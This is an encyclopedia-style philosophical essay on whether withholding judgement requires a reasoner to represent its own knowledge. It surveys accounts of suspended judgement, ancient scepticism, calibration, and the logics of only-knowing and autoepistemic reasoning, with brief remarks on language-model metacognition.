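# Whether a rational reasoner must represent its own knowledge, and what withholding judgement requires

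## The argument that a rational judge must know what it knows

In philosophy, self-knowledge is what a person knows about her own mind, including her sensations, wishes, beliefs and knowledge. People can often tell whether they know something, say so, and explain how they came to know it. Many philosophers have held that nobody could be a rational judge without this ability. Others think that a reasoner can respond well to evidence, and withhold judgement when there is too little evidence, without any view of its own state of knowledge. The dispute belongs to epistemology, the theory of knowledge, but it also arises in logic, decision theory and research on animals, small children and language models (AI systems that produce text).

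Suppose a local historian asks four people what year the miller Thomas Reed married. The right answer is 1742. Anna has no idea and guesses 1742. Nothing comes to Ben's mind, and he stays silent. Clara says, "I don't know." David says, "1742. I know because I read it in the register."

Anna and David give the same answer, but only David's tracks the truth. Had Reed married in 1745, the parish register would have shown 1745 and David would have said 1745, while Anna would still have said 1742. Tracking is a relation between an answer and a fact, so it doesn't require David to have any opinion about himself. If he had read the register twenty years ago and forgotten doing so, the date might pop into his head and he might call it a guess. His answer would still depend on the fact, but he would no longer represent himself as knowing it. Representing one's knowledge is also different from reporting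 it. David might be aware that he knows the date and keep quiet out of discretion, and Clara might say "I don't know" to every stranger out of habit, without consulting her memory.

Ben is the hardest case. He may never think about his own knowledge. But if dates come to his mind only when he has learned them, he will answer when he knows and stay silent when he doesn't, and over a hundred questions his record could match that of someone who checks her memory before each reply. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) distinguishes between whether a system contains information about its own reliability, whether it uses that information to decide which conclusions to keep, and whether the information is available when the system assesses itself. Ben's memory contains and uses a good deal of this information, but perhaps none of it is available to him as a fact about himself.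 Much of the dispute is over whether he therefore lacks anything a judge needs.

### The basic terms

A first-order attitude is about the world, such as the belief that Reed married in 1742. A higher-order attitude is about one's own attitudes, evidence or competence, such as David's belief that he knows the date, or his suspicion that he misreads old handwriting. Evidence can also be first-order or higher-order. In Agolli's example, an AI agent studies the source code of a software library and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. A reviewer with an excellent record then warns that investigations of this kind usually turn out to be defective, but points to no particular mistake. The code is first-order evidence about the function. The warning is higher-order evidence because it bears directly on the quality of the agent's reasoning and only indirectly on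 the function. A belief's *grounds* are whatever supports it, such as evidence, an argument or a reliable source, and David's ground for his belief about the date is the register.

*Self-access* is a reasoner's ability to represent what it knows and does not know, and to use that representation. Metacognition is broader and covers any monitoring or control of one's own thinking, with or without concepts such as "belief" and "knowledge". According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), it can operate without awareness or introspection. So evidence that a creature has metacognition is not by itself evidence that it has self-access.

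If Clara has considered the question and settled on neither answer, she is *withholding*, or suspending, judgement. Philosophers disagree about what kind of state this is. *Non-belief* is merely the lack of a belief. A stone also has no belief about Reed's wedding, and neither does someone who has never heard of Reed. *Abstaining* is the outward act of giving no answer, for any reason. Ben abstains, and so would someone who knew the date but kept it secret.

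Belief also comes in degrees, called *confidence* or credence, which range from 0 to 1. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and frequency. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which she gave rain a 70% chance. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

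### The argument in steps

The case for self-access fits into three premises and a conclusion.

1. Judging a question includes the option of withholding. A judge can accept an answer, reject it, or settle on neither.
2. Choosing that option well requires registering whether one's position is good enough to settle the question.
3. To register whether one's position is good enough is to represent one's own knowledge.
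4. So a competent judge needs self-access.

The opening premise is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* (2010) explains that Greek philosophers after Aristotle recognised three attitudes a thinker can take to how things seem: assent, rejection and suspension of judgement. A machine that answered every question with a year, whatever its records held, would hardly be judging when Reed married.

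The most natural support for premise 2 comes from professional life. According to a report by the American Medical Association (2019), a doctor's ethical duty of competence includes recognising when she can and cannot provide appropriate care for the patient in front of her. A doctor who recognises that she cannot may look for more information, postpone treatment or hand the patient to a colleague, whereas one who never notices the limits of her skill will do these things only by accident.

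Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same line of thought to language models. They divide human judgement into seven stages, one of which is monitoring uncertainty, detecting errors, estimating confidence and, where necessary, withholding judgement. They claim that language models lack this stage entirely: "Humans can refrain from judging; LLMs must predict." This contrast needs further argument, because a model must predict the next piece of text, and that text can be "I don't know". Quattrociocchi and colleagues anticipate this objection, replying that such phrases are linguistic constructions and do not express any internal signal of confidence. That is a contested empirical claim about what goes on inside the models, and the survey of metacognition in language models reports signs that they have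 some.

The weak point of the argument is the word "registering", which has two possible senses. In the first, to register something is to behave differently depending on it. A thermostat registers the temperature in this sense, and Ben registers his ignorance, since he falls silent when he has learned nothing. Premise 2 is then hard to deny, because a judge whose withholding was unrelated to the strength of its position could withhold well only by luck, but premise 3 looks false. In the second sense, to register one's position is to take note of it *as* one's own, which makes premise 3 close to true by definition and premise 2 contentious. The argument needs a single sense that makes both premises true.

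Decision theory gives some reason to doubt that a rational reasoner must represent its own knowledge. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, follows the philosopher Frank Ramsey in treating a degree of belief as a disposition to act. Being 70% confident of something means being prepared to stake things of value on it at matching odds. People place such bets all day without announcing them, for instance when they step off a kerb trusting that they have looked the right way for the country they are in. On this view, someone with a middling degree of belief is already uncertain and needs no further attitude about how uncertain she is. A pedestrian who stops because she is unsure whether a car is coming is thinking about the road, not about her own beliefs. This leaves open whether her caution amounts to withholding judgement or only to hesitating. The following sections test each of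 the three premises.

### Five strengths of the conclusion

"A rational judge needs self-access" can mean at least five things, and an objection that destroys one of them may leave the next untouched.

| What needs self-access | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|
| Belief | A creature that has beliefs but cannot represent them |
| Knowledge | Someone who knows the date but cannot tell that she knows it |
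| Rational belief | Someone whose beliefs fit her evidence and one another, though she has no view, or a wrong one, of what she believes |
| Withholding | Someone who takes up a question and rightly settles on neither answer, with no thought about her own position |
| Responsible assertion | A speaker on whom others may properly rely, though she cannot tell whether she knows what she tells them |

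The claim about belief is the most ambitious. One argument for it, which Roush rejects, is that a belief is a kind of feeling, and it is hard to see how a mind could have a feeling that it did not feel. If beliefs are instead dispositions to act, this difficulty disappears, because people are often wrong about how they are disposed to act. Roush's main example is implicit bias. People who sincerely deny any prejudice still favour some job applications over others that differ only in the racial association of the name. If these people are mistaken about what they believe, then having a belief does not guarantee knowing that one has it. But this would not show that a creature with no self-access at all could have beliefs, because the people in these experiments are usually right about their own minds.

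People who make the claim about knowledge often rely on positive introspection, the principle that if you know something, you know that you know it. Negative introspection is the principle that if you don't know something, you know that you don't know it. One test case for positive introspection is David, who after twenty years has the right date but no memory of the register. Philosophers disagree about whether he still knows the date.

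Most of the modern debate has concerned rational belief. Roush counts Donald Davidson, Wilfrid Sellars, Sydney Shoemaker, Richard Moran and Robert Brandom among the philosophers who think that a rational being must have more or less accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. Barnett, in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, separates three grades of this requirement. The strongest requires a rational person who believes something to know that she believes it. The second requires only that she believe that she believes it. The weakest requires only that she not believe she lacks a belief that she has. The two stronger grades seem to set off a regress, since each higher-order belief falls under the same rule and so requires a further belief about it. Barnett opposes all three grades but does not think the regress is decisive against the stronger two. The rule that one should believe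 whatever follows from one's beliefs also requires infinitely many beliefs, and few philosophers conclude from this that logic has no bearing on rationality.

Two arguments for such requirements have been the most influential. The first starts from G. E. Moore's observation that it is absurd to assert sentences like "Reed married in 1742, but I don't believe that he did," even though they are consistent and might be true. A requirement to know one's own beliefs would explain the absurdity, but Barnett finds that none of the ways of deriving the requirement from Moore's observation works. The second argument is that someone who is wrong about her own degrees of belief will accept as fair a set of bets that guarantees her a loss. Roush replies that even gross ignorance of one's own beliefs need not have this result, as long as the person follows a suitable rule for connecting her higher-order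 beliefs with her first-order ones. On Roush's account, a mistake about one's own beliefs is a lack of knowledge, like a mistake about anything else, and breaks no rule of probability.

A defender of the claim about withholding can concede that animals may believe things, and that people may know things without being able to tell that they do, but still maintain that withholding judgement involves having a view of where one stands. Raleigh, in *Suspending is Believing*, argues that withholding consists partly in a belief, roughly that one cannot yet tell whether the thing is so. If he is right, Clara may be withholding and Ben is not.

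The claim about assertion is the most modest because it doesn't apply to private thought. Anna does no harm by guessing a date to herself. But when she says "1742" to a historian who plans to print it, and doesn't say she is guessing, she invites him to rely on her. He then has grounds for complaint even though the date is correct.

The numbered argument relies on premises about withholding judgement, so it most directly supports the claim about withholding. Extending it to belief would require a further premise, that nothing counts as a believer unless it can also withhold judgement well. Davidson and others have offered reasons for tying belief to higher-order capacities, but those reasons must be assessed separately from this argument.

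### Socrates and the sceptics

The ideal of knowing what one knows goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides* (1927 translation). Critias proposes that temperance is self-knowledge, which Socrates takes to mean knowing what one knows and what one does not know. Socrates then asks whether such knowledge is possible and what good it would do. He argues that a vision that saw only itself and other visions, and no colours, would be absurd, so knowledge whose only object is knowledge is at least suspect. He leaves open whether it is possible because he doubts that he is competent to decide.

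His other objection has held up better. Even if someone had knowledge of knowledge and nothing else, they could not tell a real doctor from an impostor, because the only way to test a doctor is to ask about health and disease and check the answers, and that takes knowledge of medicine. Plato's Socrates concludes that knowledge of knowledge would show at most *that* one knows, never *what* one knows. The same holds for David. He can tell that the register is a good source because he is familiar with parish registers, and a general ability to look inward would not give him that familiarity. Premise 3 therefore has to allow that whatever represents one's knowledge of a subject may have to draw on knowledge of that same subject.

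In Plato's *Apology*, at 21d, Socrates says that when he does not know a thing, he does not think that he knows it. This is weaker than the claim later writers gave him, that he knew nothing except that he knew nothing. Vázquez, in *Suspension of Belief* (2024), points out that the later sentence appears nowhere in Plato. The statement at 21d is the counterpart, for knowledge, of Barnett's mildest requirement. It requires only that a person not make a mistake about herself, and she could meet it by having no opinion about her own knowledge. A page later, however, at 22d, Socrates speaks of having known his own ignorance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes him to know that he lacks knowledge of the most important matters. The experts he questions think that they have such knowledge, but they cannot give satisfactory reasons for their claims.

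Arcesilaus, who led Plato's Academy in the third century BCE, adopted withholding as a general policy, or at least argued that his Stoic opponents should. The Stoics held that a wise person assents only to "cognitive" impressions, which are true, are produced in the right way by their objects, and are of a kind that could not be false. Arcesilaus answered that a false impression could be exactly like any true one, as when someone mistakes one egg for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arcesilaus* (2005) sets out the argument that if no impression is cognitive, and if it is irrational to assent to any other kind, as the Stoics maintained, then it is irrational to assent to anything. Here withholding results from assessing one's own position, as premise 2 requires. But the premises came from the Stoics, and scholars still dispute whether Arcesilaus accepted the conclusion.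 Cicero reports that he denied knowing even that he was ignorant. If so, he could recommend withholding without claiming to know of his own ignorance, and the self-access that withholding needs may be something less than knowledge.

The Pyrrhonian sceptics described withholding judgement quite differently. Sextus Empiricus, whose books from the second century CE are the fullest source for the school, describes inquirers who set out to discover which appearances were true, found the opposing sides equally convincing, and came to a halt. He calls the resulting state "a standstill of the intellect". As Vázquez reads him, this state is a feeling that comes over the inquirer, not a choice, and the words "I suspend judgement" report an inability to say which side is convincing. On this description, the balance of considerations stops the inquirer, who does not first have to judge their own competence.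 Sextus adds that the two sides *appear* equal to the person who suspends, and it is not clear whether that appearance concerns the matter in dispute or the person's own state.

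## What state of mind withholding judgement is

Sextus's "standstill of the intellect" might be a mere absence of belief or some kind of opinion, and the argument for self-access depends on which it is. On the simplest account, withholding is only non-belief. Roderick Chisholm, an American epistemologist, described withholding a hypothesis as accepting neither it nor its negation. If he is right, anyone with no belief about when Reed married is withholding judgement on the date, and needs no view of their own mind to do so. Friedman (2013) argues in *Suspended Judgment* that he is wrong, and several later accounts start from her counterexamples.

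### From non-belief to an attitude

Withholding judgement on a question requires more than having no belief about the answer. Cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they weren't withholding judgement, because they could not have understood the question. A person must also have engaged with the question in some way, which Friedman illustrates by asking whether Charles de Gaulle took a walk along the Seine on 24 July 1967. Almost everyone can understand this question and almost no one has a belief about the answer, but people who have never thought about de Gaulle's movements that day have not suspended judgement on them.

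The natural fix is to require that she has considered the proposition. Ralph Wedgwood says that one suspends judgement when one consciously considers a proposition but neither believes nor disbelieves it. Friedman answers with a story about two readers who come across the question whether Friedman's mother sat on the jury in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. The first quickly recognises that he has no relevant evidence, and suspends judgement. The second knows a bit about Friedman and begins to think about what else he knows that might help. Before he gets far, the plumber arrives to fix his leaky shower, and he drops the question. While he explains the leak, he is like the first reader in having considered the question and having no belief about the answer. But he has only stopped thinking about it and isn't withholding judgement, so withholding must involve something else.

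Friedman also denies that withholding requires having considered the question, since a blow to the head or a brain operation could in principle make someone agnostic. Such strange cases prove little by themselves, but they illustrate an assumption she makes throughout her paper, that whether someone is withholding depends on their current state, however they got into it.

Friedman also rejects two richer versions of the non-belief view. On the first, the withholder actively resists both beliefs. But a woman with a horror of spiders may resist every belief about whether spiders have good eyesight, simply to avoid thinking about spiders, without taking any position on the question. On the second, the withholder lacks a belief for epistemic reasons, meaning reasons to do with her evidence or her chances of knowing. Friedman imagines a man who is agnostic about whether Martians exist because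 there is no way to find out. NASA then announces that they do. He accepts that his reasons have gone, but he has been agnostic for so long that he can't stop at once. Something must make it true that he is still withholding. It can't be his reasons, which he has lost, and he has gained nothing new, so whatever makes him agnostic now was already there alongside the reasons. Friedman concludes that it is an attitude that expresses, represents or simply *is* his indecision.

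Friedman doesn't claim to have ruled out every possible non-belief view, and Guilielmo has since revived the approach. A revived version needs no self-access as long as it remains a view about non-belief, but it has to explain the difference between the two readers without the attitude Friedman wants to add. Archer's account, which appeals to competently considered evidence, suggests one way to do this, because the second reader had hardly begun to consider his evidence. A person can also consider evidence competently without having any opinion about how well she is doing it. Someone who thought about a question years ago and has since forgotten what she concluded would be a harder case for this kind of account.

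### Withholding as a belief about oneself

Raleigh accepts Friedman's counterexamples and proposes that the missing attitude is a belief. On his account, a person withholds judgement about whether p when three things are true of her:

1. She believes that she cannot yet tell, on her evidence, whether p.
2. She neither believes p nor disbelieves it.
3. Her belief that she cannot tell is her reason for remaining neutral.

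The first reader meets all three conditions, and the second lacks the belief that one can't tell. Condition 2 excludes the football supporter who admits that she can't tell whether her team will win but believes it anyway. Condition 3 excludes someone whose belief that he can't tell gives him a headache, which makes him forget the question. His belief causes his neutrality but isn't his reason for it. The belief can be as simple as thinking that nothing so far points clearly either way. It requires no theory of evidence and no prediction of what more thought would reveal.

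Sean Crawford and Michael Bergmann held similar views before Raleigh. Crawford held in 2004 that withholding judgement about p requires believing that one neither believes nor disbelieves it. Bergmann wrote a year later that it involves "attitudes towards attitudes towards p", because nobody can resist both believing and disbelieving something without considering the prospect of each. Masny (2020), in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, starts from Crawford's view, which combines being neutral with believing that one is neutral. Masny adds an intention to judge the matter one way or the other.

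Masny supports the addition with a story about Ada, who says that she is suspending judgement about whether her flight will be late, and who correctly believes that she has no belief about it. Shortly before departure she hears an official announcement of an hour-long repair, but she still says that she is suspending judgement. Crawford's two conditions don't explain what has gone wrong, because people are aware of lacking beliefs on many matters, such as the height of the world's tallest tree, without being under any pressure to settle them. If withholding includes an intention to judge, Ada is failing to act on her own intention when the evidence arrives.

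These philosophers all think that withholding requires some view of one's own mind, but they differ on which view. Masny requires a belief about what one believes. Raleigh, like Crawford in another passage, requires a thought about how good one's position is. A student who has just read a proof may be aware that she hasn't made up her mind, while suspecting that the proof settles the matter. She meets Masny's requirement but not Raleigh's. Premise 3 of the argument for self-access needs Raleigh's version, since a judge who represents her position as not good enough represents more than her lack of a belief.

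On any account of this type, nobody can withhold judgement on everything, because each case of withholding involves a belief. Raleigh accepts this consequence. A sceptic with no beliefs could not withhold judgement in Raleigh's sense, but Arcesilaus could if he believed he was ignorant, even if he denied knowing it.

### Withholding as an open question

Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, starts from a puzzle that her earlier argument creates. Weak evidence is a good reason not to believe something, but if withholding is an attitude beyond not believing, why would a rational person adopt it? She answers that withholding keeps the question open. She argues that a person withholds judgement on a question if and only if they are in an inquiring state of mind about it, which means that they aim to settle it and are at least slightly alert to relevant information.

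Someone who withholds judgement about a question need not be doing anything to answer it. Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, compares withholding to curiosity, which someone can keep up for a lifetime without looking for the answer. Both attitudes are directed at questions. In English one can suspend judgement about *whether* or *when* Reed married, but not *that* he married in 1742. She also thinks withholding isn't an attitude to the whole set of possible answers, because someone who has never heard of sulphur can suspend judgement about what the earth's core consists of, even though they can't think the answer "sulphur".

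On this account, Clara's withholding is about Reed, not herself, and she could withhold without any belief about what she knows. But Friedman also says that people usually search their memory before they begin to inquire, and that they suspend judgement partly in response to recognising that the answer isn't there. Remarks like this lead Raleigh to suspect that the inquiring attitude does contain a belief about oneself. Friedman can reply that what prompts an attitude need not be part of it, and in *Why Suspend Judging?* she describes the decision that one lacks the answer as implicit.

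The disagreement depends on the same ambiguity as the word "registering" did. Suppose Ben's memory search fails. On Friedman's account, he is withholding judgement if that failure alone starts him wondering when Reed married, even though he hasn't thought about himself, but not if he drops the question. Clara's words don't settle whether she is withholding judgement either, since Friedman points out that saying or thinking "I don't know" is not sufficient for it.

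Friedman's positive account has also forced her to withdraw an earlier verdict. If everyone who wonders about a question is withholding judgement on it, the second reader was already withholding when he began to think about the jury. Friedman now says the conclusion she drew from such interruptions was wrong, because it encourages the idea that withholding comes only at the end of an inquiry. Philosophers who reject her account can still use the plumber example against the non-belief view, but for her the de Gaulle example is now the stronger objection.

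### Where the two accounts come apart

Raleigh's main argument against Friedman starts from the premise that evidence can make withholding judgement reasonable or unreasonable. Withholding judgement on the year of Reed's wedding is reasonable when the evidence is evenly balanced, and unreasonable when the reasoner has a clear photograph of the register. Evidence indicates what is the case, so it bears directly only on attitudes that involve some commitment about what is the case, such as beliefs, guesses and degrees of confidence. Imagining that Reed married in 1742 involves no such commitment, so no evidence could make it a mistake, and holding a question open involves no such commitment either. Raleigh concludes that Friedman can't explain why withholding depends on evidence in this way, whereas evidence obviously can support or undermine a belief that one cannot tell.

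An intention not to believe something looks like a counterexample, since it takes no stand and yet strong evidence can make it unreasonable. Raleigh replies that the intention's rationality derives from that of the belief it concerns. But he weakens his argument elsewhere by allowing that a simple creature, which forms beliefs when it has good evidence and otherwise does nothing, responds rationally to weak evidence when it lacks a belief. Non-belief takes no stand on anything, so if Friedman made it a condition of withholding, which she does not, evidence could bear on withholding through it. Raleigh sees this, and asks instead how an attitude that takes no stand could be a person's *reason* for staying neutral. This is a fair question, but it presupposes that withholding contains a reason for neutrality, which a defender of the question-directed view can deny.

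The person who has given up inquiry is a harder case for Friedman. Many agnostics about God never expect to find out and have stopped trying. Nobody knows how to test whether the universe began ten minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories. Raleigh's oddest example is a neurologist wearing a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when they are not. She may withhold judgement about her own brain because she is convinced any answer she settled on would be wrong.

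Friedman replies that a stalled inquiry can leave the question open, since a detective who has exhausted every lead may reasonably remain curious about how the thief got out of the building. She also thinks that people with no interest in a question have gone back to having no attitude towards it. Raleigh finds this plausible for trivial questions, such as whether the number of hairs in his left nostril is odd, but rejects it for the weary agnostic, who takes the question seriously and has a settled view that nobody can answer it. Friedman could count mere openness to new information as an inquiring state of mind, but then people would be inquiring into nearly everything they know, since they would take notice of evidence against it.

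The weary agnostic is also a problem for Masny. He thinks it is inappropriate to intend something one believes is impossible, and he infers that it is inappropriate to withhold judgement on a question one believes nobody can answer. If he is right, many lifelong agnostics are making a mistake. Raleigh's account handles these cases better than either of its rivals.

Masny reports Friedman's argument that simple creatures can be curious although they cannot represent their own epistemic position, which would suit an account of withholding modelled on curiosity. Toddlers and dogs seem to be such creatures. A dog that stops at a fork in the path and looks from one branch to the other, for instance, has no obvious opinion about what it is in a position to know. Raleigh replies that people may call a hesitating toddler or dog uncertain but would find it strange to call it agnostic, and that his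 account explains why. Masny adds that a toddler's curiosity would not show that it can withhold judgement, and that nobody has established that toddlers can't represent mental states. In one study he cites, 15-month-old infants looked longer when a person who should have had a false belief about an object's location searched for it in its true location.

But Masny also warns that everyday descriptions are poor evidence about minds, since people readily credit robots with emotions. His warning applies equally to Raleigh's point about what sounds strange. Experiments are needed to determine whether a dog's hesitation depends on any estimate of its own ignorance.

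### Several ways of being neutral

Part of the trouble may be that philosophers have used one name for several states. In *Being Neutral*, McGrath separates four. *Agnosticism*, in his sense, is having a confidence too low for belief and too high for disbelief. *Refraining* from judgement is intentionally not forming a belief. *Suspending* judgement is holding off on forming a belief because one aims to judge later or once some condition holds. *Inquiring* is aiming to find out.

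Being agnostic, inquiring and putting off judgement do not always occur together. An American with no interest in whether Manchester United or Chelsea has the better goalkeeper may be agnostic when a friend asks, without putting anything off. A baseball umpire deciding whether a pitch was a strike is inquiring, but he isn't refraining from judgement, since he is trying to reach one at once. Someone reading the only record of whether a politician ordered a prisoner's torture, minutes before an official destroys it, has good reason not to put off judgement, although the document may leave the odds about even.

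McGrath's agnosticism involves no thought about oneself, but suspending judgement does in a way, because its aim concerns one's own future judgement. That aim needn't rest on any assessment of one's evidence. McGrath allows, for example, that someone might put off judging until a cult leader gives permission.

Wagner (2024), in *Committing to Indecision*, instead defines suspending judgement as committing oneself to indecision. A person is undecided when they have taken up a question, regard at least two answers as still possible, and have settled on none of them. Uriah, an amateur astronomer who is reading about what happened before the Big Bang, is merely undecided. Agnes, a physicist, has worked on the question for decades and concluded that science will never answer it, so she treats her indecision as the outcome and closes the inquiry. Jane, a juror, feels drawn towards a guilty verdict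 after hearing the first of four witnesses, but commits herself to staying undecided until she has heard the rest. Luke, a lay judge, only simulates indecision, because he believes what he heard on an illegally obtained tape but reasons about the defendant's guilt as if he were undecided about it.

Agnes resembles Raleigh's weary agnostic, and Jane is keeping a question open as Friedman describes, so Raleigh and Friedman may each be right about a different state. Wagner's account also covers the reader whom the plumber interrupted, who can be undecided, as Uriah is, without having suspended judgement. It can also describe a change of mind that the non-belief view leaves out. If Agnes hears that a sceptical colleague has come round to a new theory, she may reopen the question and return to plain indecision, although she has no belief about the answer before or after.

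Wagner does not say that committing oneself to indecision requires a belief about oneself. Uriah does not need to represent his indecision, but it is hard to see how Agnes could treat hers as the outcome, or how Jane could resolve to prolong hers, without representing it in some way.

| Account | Does withholding include a view of oneself? |
|---|---|
| Non-belief (Chisholm) | No |
| Competently considered evidence (Archer) | Not unless competence itself requires one |
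| Raleigh | Yes, a belief that one cannot yet tell |
| Crawford, Masny | Yes, a belief that one has no belief either way |
| Bergmann | Yes, attitudes towards believing and disbelieving |
| Friedman | No, though people usually notice a gap in their knowledge first |
| McGrath | Suspending includes an aim about one's own judging; agnosticism includes nothing of the kind |
| Wagner | Apparently yes for committed indecision, no for plain indecision |

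If Raleigh is right, premise 3 is easy to defend, because withholding judgement already includes representing one's position as inadequate. But premise 1, that judging includes the option of withholding, becomes harder to defend. Raleigh's simple creature never withholds in his sense, yet it responds well to its evidence, and Ben is much like it. A defender of self-access has to explain why a judge needs to be able to withhold in Raleigh's demanding sense, rather than merely lack beliefs at the right times.

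### Withholding and middling confidence

Another possibility is that withholding judgement is just having a degree of confidence near 0.5, which would make self-access unnecessary. Evidence clearly bears on degrees of confidence, and a middling confidence differs from having no opinion. The proposal also fits Roush's example of the pedestrian at the kerb.

Friedman's objection, which Raleigh takes up, uses a large number of independent propositions. Suppose a historian has no idea which, if any, of ten couples from ten unconnected parishes married in an odd-numbered year. She withholds judgement on each couple, with a confidence of 0.5. If she is consistent, her confidence that all ten married in odd years will be 0.5 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.001, and her confidence that at least one did will be about 0.999. Yet she has no evidence about any of the couples, and it seems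 that she may withhold judgement on these two claims too. If so, withholding can't be a confidence near 0.5. Widening the range of confidences that count as withholding only postpones the problem, because with twenty couples her confidence that all of them married in odd years falls below one in a million. A range wide enough for any number of couples would include every confidence between 0 and 1, and then everyone who wasn't certain either way would count as withholding.

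The same point holds for a single proposition, such as whether a lottery ticket will win. The ticket's owner may put the chance at one in ten million and still withhold judgement before the draw. If withholding were a middling confidence, nobody could do this, and people seem able to. A critic could insist that a sensible person would believe, at such odds, that the ticket will lose, but the argument depends only on whether people can withhold, not on whether they should.

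McGrath's agnosticism is a kind of middling confidence, but he doesn't tie it to numbers. The ticket owner is agnostic about winning if her confidence that she will win is not low enough for disbelief. McGrath distinguishes agnosticism from suspending judgement because different reasons justify each. For example, a patient has suspicious spots on her skin, has had several false alarms before, and knows that a definitive test result will arrive in a few days. The coming result gives her a good reason to put off judging whether the spots are cancerous, but no reason to become half confident that they are. McGrath also thinks that people can put off judgement on a question without having any degree of confidence in an answer. A student who finds a question about neurotransmitters and depression in a neuroscience textbook on the first day of term may decline to form even a rough estimate until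 he knows more about the field.

The pedestrian can therefore be uncertain without withholding judgement. On Raleigh's account, withholding judgement also requires her to believe that she can't yet tell whether a car is coming. On Friedman's account, the question must be open for her, as it presumably is if she looks again before stepping off the kerb.

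## How a reasoner can establish that it does not know

If Raleigh is right, people who withhold judgement believe that they can't yet tell what the answer is, and they need some way of arriving at that belief. Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to build machines that reason by logical deduction. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued that a robot will often have to conclude that the information in its memory isn't enough to answer a question, and that it must therefore look elsewhere. *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), also by McCarthy, gives the example of a telephone number. If a robot has the number in memory, or has a procedure for getting it, it can show this by routine deduction. To show that it doesn't know the number and can't work it out, the robot has to establish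 that nothing its memory implies gives the number.

A simpler machine might, like Ben, draw no conclusion about itself and just go to the phone book whenever a search of its memory finds nothing. How well it would do depends on how reliably a failed search indicates ignorance.

### Knowing something and knowing nothing more

Logicians write Kp for "the reasoner knows that p" and ¬ for "not". Negative introspection is the principle that ¬Kp implies K¬Kp. According to *When Do Introspection Axioms Matter for Multi-Agent Epistemic Reasoning?* (2019), philosophers argued about this principle and its positive counterpart from the early days of the logic of knowledge, while computer scientists and game theorists later largely took both for granted. Negative introspection doesn't explain how a reasoner finds out that it doesn't know something.

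Schwering's university lecture slides, *Reasoning about (Lack of) Knowledge*, describe a card player who knows that Jane holds the ace of spades or the ace of hearts, but not which, and so needs a strategy that wins in either case. Let s be "Jane holds the ace of spades" and h be "Jane holds the ace of hearts". Knowing "s or h" doesn't imply not knowing s, because a player who has glimpsed the ace of spades in Jane's hand knows both s and "s or h".

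The standard way to model this is to list the deals the player still regards as possible. The player knows whatever is true in all of them.

| What the player has learned | Deals still possible | Knows "s or h"? | Knows of a particular ace that Jane holds it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane holds at least one of the two aces | Spades alone, hearts alone, both | Yes | No |
| Jane holds the ace of spades | Spades alone, both | Yes | Yes |
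| Jane holds the ace of hearts but not the ace of spades | Hearts alone | Yes | Yes |

"I know that s or h" is true in every row, so it can't imply the ignorance found only in the top one. Levesque (1987), in *All I Know*, supplied what was missing by extending a logic of belief so that it could express that someone believes a certain proposition and nothing more. In the version that Halpern and Lakemeyer (2018), in *Multi-Agent Only Knowing*, set out, a reasoner knows only p when the possible deals are exactly those in which p is true. Ignorance can now be proved:

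1. All the player knows is "s or h". So in every deal the player has ruled out, Jane holds neither ace.
2. Suppose the player also knew s. Then Jane would hold the ace of spades in every deal still possible.
3. It would follow that "Jane holds spades or doesn't hold hearts" was true in every deal whatsoever. In the possible deals she would hold spades, and in the ruled-out deals she wouldn't hold hearts.
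4. But that statement is false if Jane holds hearts alone, and nothing about the cards makes such a deal contradictory. So the player doesn't know s.

The same argument with the suits swapped shows that the player doesn't know h. If the player then learns that Jane lacks the ace of hearts, the conclusion no longer follows, because "s or h" is no longer all the player knows. Logicians call such reasoning *nonmonotonic* because new information can cancel a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary deduction.

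Schwering points out that ordinary logic cannot express in a single formula that someone knows "s or h" but not which. An observer can see that the player's information implies neither s nor h, but the player can't report this using only sentences about cards, since "not s" means that Jane lacks the ace of spades. A reasoner can therefore fail to reach an answer without representing its own knowledge, but it needs some way of representing that knowledge to *conclude* that it is ignorant. The player may not need this conclusion, because it can find a strategy that wins in either case by checking each possible play against both hands, which only requires reasoning about cards.

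The designer of a database can stipulate the premise "this is all I know." *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited* (2010) describes the usual convention, on which a knowledge base believes exactly those sentences that its contents imply. A human player can't stipulate this. She may be sure that she has learned only one fact about Jane's hand, but if she also knows that Jane hums when holding the ace of spades, and Jane is humming, then she knows more than she thought. Levesque's logic shows what follows from the premise, but the premise is itself a claim about what the reasoner knows, and for a person it may be no easier to establish than the ignorance it is meant to prove.

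### "If I had an older brother, I would know it"

People also use their own ignorance as evidence about the world. Reichgelt (1989), in *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief*, takes an example from the computer scientist Robert Moore. Reichgelt has no direct evidence that he lacks an older brother, but he believes he would know if he had one. Since he knows of none, he concludes that he has none. Moore called this *autoepistemic* reasoning, or reasoning from one's own beliefs. Someone who reasoned that most graduates of his university are eldest sons, and so he probably is too, would be relying on probability instead.

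The inference is valid, so its conclusion can be false only if one of its premises is false. Often the false premise is "I would know it". *Inference Policies* (2013) gives the example of a wife who tells an inspector that her husband could not have been cheating on her, since she would surely have known. People are usually well informed about their brothers but less so about what their families are trying to hide from them.

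The same paper considers a reasoner who counts as believing something when her confidence in it is above a threshold. Suppose the wife is 95% confident that her husband is cheating. With a threshold of 90%, she believes it. If she becomes more cautious and raises the threshold to 99%, she no longer believes it, but if she still thinks she would know if he were cheating, she must infer that he is faithful. Her caution has led her to a conclusion that goes strongly against her own evidence. Anyone who adopts a stricter standard for knowing therefore has to reconsider whether they would know by that standard.

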